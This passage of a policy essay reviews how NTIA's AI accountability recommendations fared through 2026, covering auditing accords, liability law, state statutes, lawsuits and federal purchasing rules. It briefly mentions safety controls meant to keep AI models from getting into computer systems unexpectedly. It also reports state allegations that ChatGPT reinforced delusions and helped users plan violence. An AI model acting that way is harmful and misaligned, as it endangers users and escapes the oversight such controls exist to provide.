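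The 17 instances are potential violations, and 32 companies are too few to show how common violations are across the city, but the difference between 17 and one is still hard to dismiss. The Comptroller's office found that the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. Complaints don't solve this problem, since applicants often don't know that a tool has screened them. An employer that ignored the law could therefore be harder to catch than one that published a bad audit.

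This is a serious problem for recommendation 6, because an agency that orders audits must first know who is using the systems. The registry of high-risk systems that NTIA suggested in recommendation 7 might help, if companies had to register their systems. The Comptroller's findings are about enforcement and don't show whether the audits made hiring fairer where employers carried them out.

### Auditors under the White House accord

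Federal policy has since moved toward outside audits through a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed on safety standards that included independent audits (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* lists the accord's four layers as controls on models, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards. The accord is "morally binding" but voluntary, and leaves room for later legislation. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a continuation of self-regulation.

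The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the resulting White House statement. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce how it will introduce controls that, among other things, keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

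Companies made similar promises in July 2023, when seven of them gave the Biden administration voluntary commitments, some of which called for outside oversight of AI systems. Fortune (2023) noted that those commitments did not specify who would do the auditing or hold the companies accountable. The 2026 accord goes further by setting a date for hiring auditors. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells AI assurance services, so she has a commercial interest in the answer, but Congress faced the same question after Enron.

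Like recommendation 6, the accord brings in outside auditors, but that is no evidence that the White House drew on NTIA's work. NTIA wanted agencies to compel audits where necessary, while the accord relies on the companies' consent. The accord also covers six companies regardless of what their customers do with the models, whereas NTIA defined high risk largely by how people use a system.

It also does little to carry out recommendation 1, which called for guidelines on what audits should cover and who is fit to perform them. The companies are due to hire their auditors a month before their minimum internal standards have to be in place. If the auditors use those standards as their criteria, they will check whether each company follows its own rules, so a company with lax rules could pass.

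## Liability, government oversight and purchasing

Audits matter only if courts, regulators or buyers act on the results. Goodman argues that all three will do better with more information about AI systems, but she doesn't say how to organize enforcement.

### Questions NTIA left to others

The NTIA report's chapter *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024) calls the workings of AI liability "largely beyond the scope of this Report." Goodman expects court cases to settle much of how it works, while agencies interpret existing law and Congress and state legislatures pass new laws. Recommendation 3 therefore asks for further work. Goodman suggests the government bring together legal experts, people affected by AI and others to advise policymakers.

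Existing law covered some harms. Four federal agencies, including the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, had declared that their powers applied to automated systems as they did to anything else. In 2015 the FTC acted against sellers of an app that supposedly detected melanoma from photographs of moles. In some later cases it made companies destroy algorithms they had built with unlawfully obtained data. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had told lenders they must explain a refusal of credit even when an algorithm was involved. The Center for Democracy & Technology warned, however, that AI companies are not always the kind of business these laws have traditionally covered, which helps them claim that the laws don't apply.

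It was less clear who should pay when several companies contribute to a harm. Suppose an employer retrains a vendor's hiring tool on its own past decisions, and the tool starts rejecting older applicants. The vendor didn't choose the data, but the employer may not have known how to test the result. Anthropic told NTIA that holding developers solely responsible for every harm could hinder progress. Salesforce, which sells customizable AI tools, put the responsibility on the customer who decides how to use them. The Campaign for AI Safety wanted developers, providers and users to be jointly responsible. Global Partners Digital, an advocacy group, would assign liability to whoever is best placed to prevent the harm. That principle is sensible, but it doesn't settle the hiring example, because each company could have prevented part of the harm.

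NTIA also left open whether liability should depend on fault. Under a fault rule, the applicant has to show that a company was careless, for instance that the vendor skipped an obvious test. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. This helps the applicant, who can't see how the vendor worked, but it makes even a careful vendor pay for failures that nobody could have foreseen.

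Another question was whether auditors should be liable for faulty audits and, if so, whether only to the companies that hired them or also to members of the public who relied on their work. The Future Society, a policy group, opposed shifting all liability onto auditors because they may be unable to detect new kinds of risk. It preferred to divide liability among developers, deployers and auditors.

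Courts can answer these questions only if somebody brings a case, and a person harmed by an AI system often doesn't know enough to bring one.

### What a rejected applicant needs to know

If a hiring tool turns down a qualified applicant because of her age, she may receive only a standard rejection. The Center for Democracy & Technology pointed out that someone in her position may not know that an AI system took part in the decision, let alone how it worked or how it treated similar people. She may therefore lack even the minimum evidence that a court needs to let a discrimination case go forward.

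Each kind of disclosure would provide some of the missing evidence. She would learn from a notice that the employer had used a tool. A published audit might show that the tool selected older applicants much less often than younger ones. The vendor's documentation might show that the vendor knew about the problem, or that it had warned the employer against using the tool this way. Either fact would help a court decide who should pay. She could still lose, but a lawyer would have evidence to use in her case.

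The same records can help the defendant. DLA Piper told NTIA that accountability work reduces a company's potential liability by showing that it was diligent. The Future Society warned that companies may commission audits mainly to escape liability, which it called "liability-washing." Goodman accepts that information and evaluations do not replace proper liability rules.

A new Colorado law would give this applicant some of what she needs. The governor signed it on 14 May 2026, and its main duties start on 1 January 2027, according to the official summary, Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). An employer must tell applicants when it uses a covered tool, and must explain the tool's role in plain language within 30 days of a decision against them. The applicant can correct wrong personal data and ask for a human to reconsider the decision. The vendor must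 give the employer documentation on the tool's intended uses, training data and known limitations. These duties resemble the disclosures Goodman wanted, but the summary doesn't cite NTIA's report.

The applicant could not sue under the new law, because it creates no new private right to sue. *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, from ArentFox Schiff, explains that only the state attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, the attorney general must first give a company 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed. The applicant could sue under existing discrimination law, and the new law sets out how courts should divide fault between developer and deployer. Holland & Knight (2026) adds that the law voids contract clauses that would make one company cover another's liability for its own discriminatory acts. A vendor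 therefore couldn't use its sales contract to pass that cost to the employer. This partly answers NTIA's question about who pays.

The law also requires less than the Colorado AI Act of 2024, which it replaced before that act took effect. The 2024 act would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and it would have required annual impact assessments. ArentFox Schiff notes that the new law drops both requirements. Colorado therefore kept much of the disclosure in NTIA's accountability chain but removed much of the evaluation. Applicants would still learn that a tool had been used in the decision about them, but there might be no assessment to show whether it discriminates.

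Applicants may gain rights in January that Colorado cannot yet enforce. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued over the state's 2024 act, and Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, reports that a federal court blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026. LawFuel says the block also covers the replacement act until 14 days after the court rules on a motion that xAI will file once Colorado finishes its rules. The draft rules of October 2026 kept the January date. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for a delay of at least 12 months after the final rules. The attorney general's office offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust.

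Connecticut has more directly addressed the worry that companies will blame automated systems for their decisions. Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that since 1 October 2026, using an automated system has not been a defense to a discrimination claim under Connecticut law.

### Safe harbors for companies

Legislators could also offer a safe harbor to companies, for example those that pass an audit. Supporters think this would encourage companies to submit to evaluation and report incidents they might otherwise hide. Engine pointed to existing federal safe harbor programs for children's online privacy and health data breaches. The Biden administration's 2023 cybersecurity strategy had proposed pairing new liability for software companies with a safe harbor. Goodman says certification could become the basis for an AI safe harbor if legislators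 chose to create one.

Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, instead urged policymakers to resist efforts to exempt those who develop, deploy or use AI from liability for the harm they cause. He also worried that companies could use automation to get around laws that require proof of intent, since a machine has no intent in the ordinary legal sense. Global Partners Digital also thought liability waivers were inappropriate, but NTIA did not take a side.

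In 2024, the case against a strong safe harbor from liability was better than the case for one, because there were few agreed audit standards. A company could have won protection by passing a weak test, leaving injured people to bear the losses from any flaws the test missed. A safe harbor will be easier to justify if audit standards improve.

California has since considered the idea but enacted something weaker. An early version of its Senate Bill 813, which Plural Policy summarizes, would have had courts presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. A person suing over an injury would have had to rebut that presumption. The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, omits the presumption and says that an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A jury could consider that a company had passed an audit and still find it liable.

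This seems a fair compromise, but it gives companies less reason to take part. The new law requires a state agency to set up a system by 1 January 2028 for approving expert auditors, called independent verification organizations, but no company has to hire one. TechNet, a technology industry group, complained that the framework in an earlier draft lacked clear incentives. The California Senate Rules Committee's analysis of that draft, *SB 813* (2026), also lists the Consumer Attorneys of California and the Electronic Frontier Foundation among the bill's opponents. Fathom, the organization sponsoring the bill, defended it by comparing it to financial accounting standards and green building certificates. Goodman uses both comparisons, but neither the analysis nor the enacted law cites her report.

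### Product liability and the suits against OpenAI

Durbin took his argument further on 29 September 2025, when he and Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act. *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Hawley's office, says the bill would classify AI systems as products so that people could bring product liability claims over them. Durbin argued that the prospect of lawsuits would force companies to design for safety. He had told NTIA much the same in 2023, so he did not necessarily get the idea from its report.

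The bill would set rules on several questions NTIA left open. According to PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act*, a developer could be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, breaking an express promise about the product, or selling one that was "defective and unreasonably dangerous." Liability for careless design depends on fault, while the "unreasonably dangerous" standard resembles the test that many American courts use for strict liability. The bill also defines the roles of developer and deployer and restricts contract terms that unfairly waive liability. National Law Review reports that individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could all sue, generally within four years.

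The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, supports the bill, and its members would gain work from it. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that it would set back American AI and the economy. The bill would also cover harms that occurred before it became law. National Law Review says this could be unfair and raise constitutional problems, because companies could not have known the rules when they acted. PolicyRisk lists the bill only as introduced.

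Some states have sued OpenAI under existing law. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each filed suit in their own state's courts. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), their main claims are that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to win users' trust and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violent attacks. Florida had sued in June, and dozens of private suits were already under way. OpenAI responded that its protections for young users lead the industry and that states should seek policies covering every AI company.

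BNN Bloomberg's *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI, saying its hurting kids* (2026) reports that the eight states rely on consumer protection law. Iowa's attorney general accused OpenAI of claiming that ChatGPT was safe while it harmed people. This approach is close to Goodman's view that companies should answer for their claims, and it doesn't require lawmakers to settle the larger questions about AI liability first. The same approach won $942 million from Meta. The allegations against OpenAI are still unproven, though, and the coalition is much smaller than the group of 42 attorneys general who sued Meta in 2023.

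### What buyers can do

Customers can also punish a bad system by buying another one, if they can tell which is better. Goodman suggests a certificate that would mark trustworthy AI, and her main example is Energy Star. In that federal program, about 1,700 manufacturers voluntarily submit products for testing and label those that meet strict energy efficiency standards. Her other example is LEED, which grades buildings on environmental performance from "certified" to "platinum."

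Goodman admits that it would be hard to win trust for an AI certificate. Researchers at New York University's Policing Project had found that distrust of both police and large technology companies made this especially hard for police technology. To address the problem, Goodman says the certifier should publish its standards and methods.

Energy Star may be a misleadingly easy case, because energy use is simple to measure and the buyer of an efficient refrigerator gets a lower electricity bill. An employer that buys a fairer hiring tool may get little for the extra money, since most of the benefit goes to applicants. A certificate would work better where a bad system harms the buyer, or where a court would hold the buyer responsible for it.

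### A central federal capacity

Under recommendation 7, a central federal staff could keep registers of high-risk systems, incidents and audits. It could also check some systems before release, collect evidence for companies' claims afterward and oversee foundation models. Goodman compares part of this role with that of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps organizations protect their computer systems.

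The closest thing to such a body in 2024 was the US AI Safety Institute at NIST. NTIA welcomed it and urged Congress to fund it. The institute tested models and worked on guidance, but could not compel companies to cooperate.

The institute continued after President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had shaped its work, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he issued a new order that described existing AI policies as barriers to American innovation and called for AI systems free of "ideological bias." In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The center kept the job of testing models under voluntary agreements with companies and concentrated on risks such as cyberattacks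 and biological weapons.

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also supported more testing and better ways to evaluate AI, which matches part of recommendations 4 and 5. Under the plan, NIST was to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI risk framework. This conflicts with NTIA's approach, which built on the original framework, including its attention to harmful bias. The plan did not propose a national register of high-risk systems or of audits.

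California is creating its own register, but for AI auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that a state agency must set it up by 1 January 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out the audits that the law covers. OpenAI supported the measure, but the Business Software Alliance opposed it because it would add state rules while national and international standards were still developing. The register should help companies find a qualified auditor, but the public won't be able to use it to learn which high-risk systems are in use or how they performed.

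H.R. 1694, a bill in Congress, would have NTIA study audits, certificates and other AI accountability measures, hold public meetings and report within 18 months, according to congress.wiki. NTIA did much of this in 2023 and 2024, but the overlap doesn't show that the bill's sponsors relied on the earlier report.

### Conditions on federal money

Recommendation 8 would use the government's position as a large customer to change how contractors and grantees manage AI. Goodman hoped companies would then adopt the same practices for their other customers. A vendor that has documented a system for one federal agency has already done most of the work needed to document it for other customers.

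The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) was already moving in this direction before NTIA published its report. OMB issued memo M-24-10 on 28 March 2024, a day after the report, but Goodman had already praised the draft memo, so her recommendation cannot explain the resemblance. The memo required agencies to test and assess AI that could affect people's rights or safety, and to stop using systems that did not meet its minimum practices by 1 December 2024. M-24-18, issued that autumn, covered purchasing and told agencies to write contracts that would get them the information they needed from vendors to assess and monitor AI.

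Trump's January 2025 order required OMB to revise both memos, and OMB issued the replacements on 3 April. Despite the administration's criticism of the old system, M-25-21, which covers agencies' use of AI, still required agencies to list their uses of AI, test "high-impact" systems before using them, write impact assessments and monitor the results. OMB dropped the separate duty to look for and reduce algorithmic discrimination, and put more weight on adopting AI quickly.

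M-25-22, the memo on purchasing, kept contract terms as a way to manage risk. In it, OMB also told agencies to avoid dependence on one vendor and to favor American AI. OMB presented the changes as a way to remove needless bureaucracy. Both pairs of memos concern what agencies use and buy, so they do less to carry out the part of recommendation 8 about grantees.

The administration also used federal purchasing for its own aims. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to buy only large language models that met principles of truth-seeking and "ideological neutrality." Goodman had also recommended using contracts to set standards for the market, but the order's standards are different, and agencies could enforce them without checking whether a vendor's hiring tool discriminated.

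### Federal action against state laws

Goodman assumed that state legislatures would help to define AI liability. The Trump administration has tried to limit what they can do. Its Action Plan of July 2025 said federal money for AI should not go to states with burdensome AI rules. In December 2025 Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* notes that the order specifically named Colorado's. According to the order, a ban on algorithmic discrimination might force AI systems to give false answers to avoid unequal results between groups. The federal government later joined xAI's suit against Colorado.

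The December order also directed the Commerce Department, acting through the head of NTIA, to make states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In 2024, NTIA had recommended attaching conditions to federal funds to spread AI safeguards. The order used such conditions to discourage states from requiring those safeguards.

Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reports that a federal proposal in July still singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, two months after the state had repealed and replaced the 2024 act containing it. An executive order cannot by itself cancel a state law, so the administration needs a court ruling or an act of Congress to block one. The threat of losing federal money may still persuade some legislatures not to pass AI laws.
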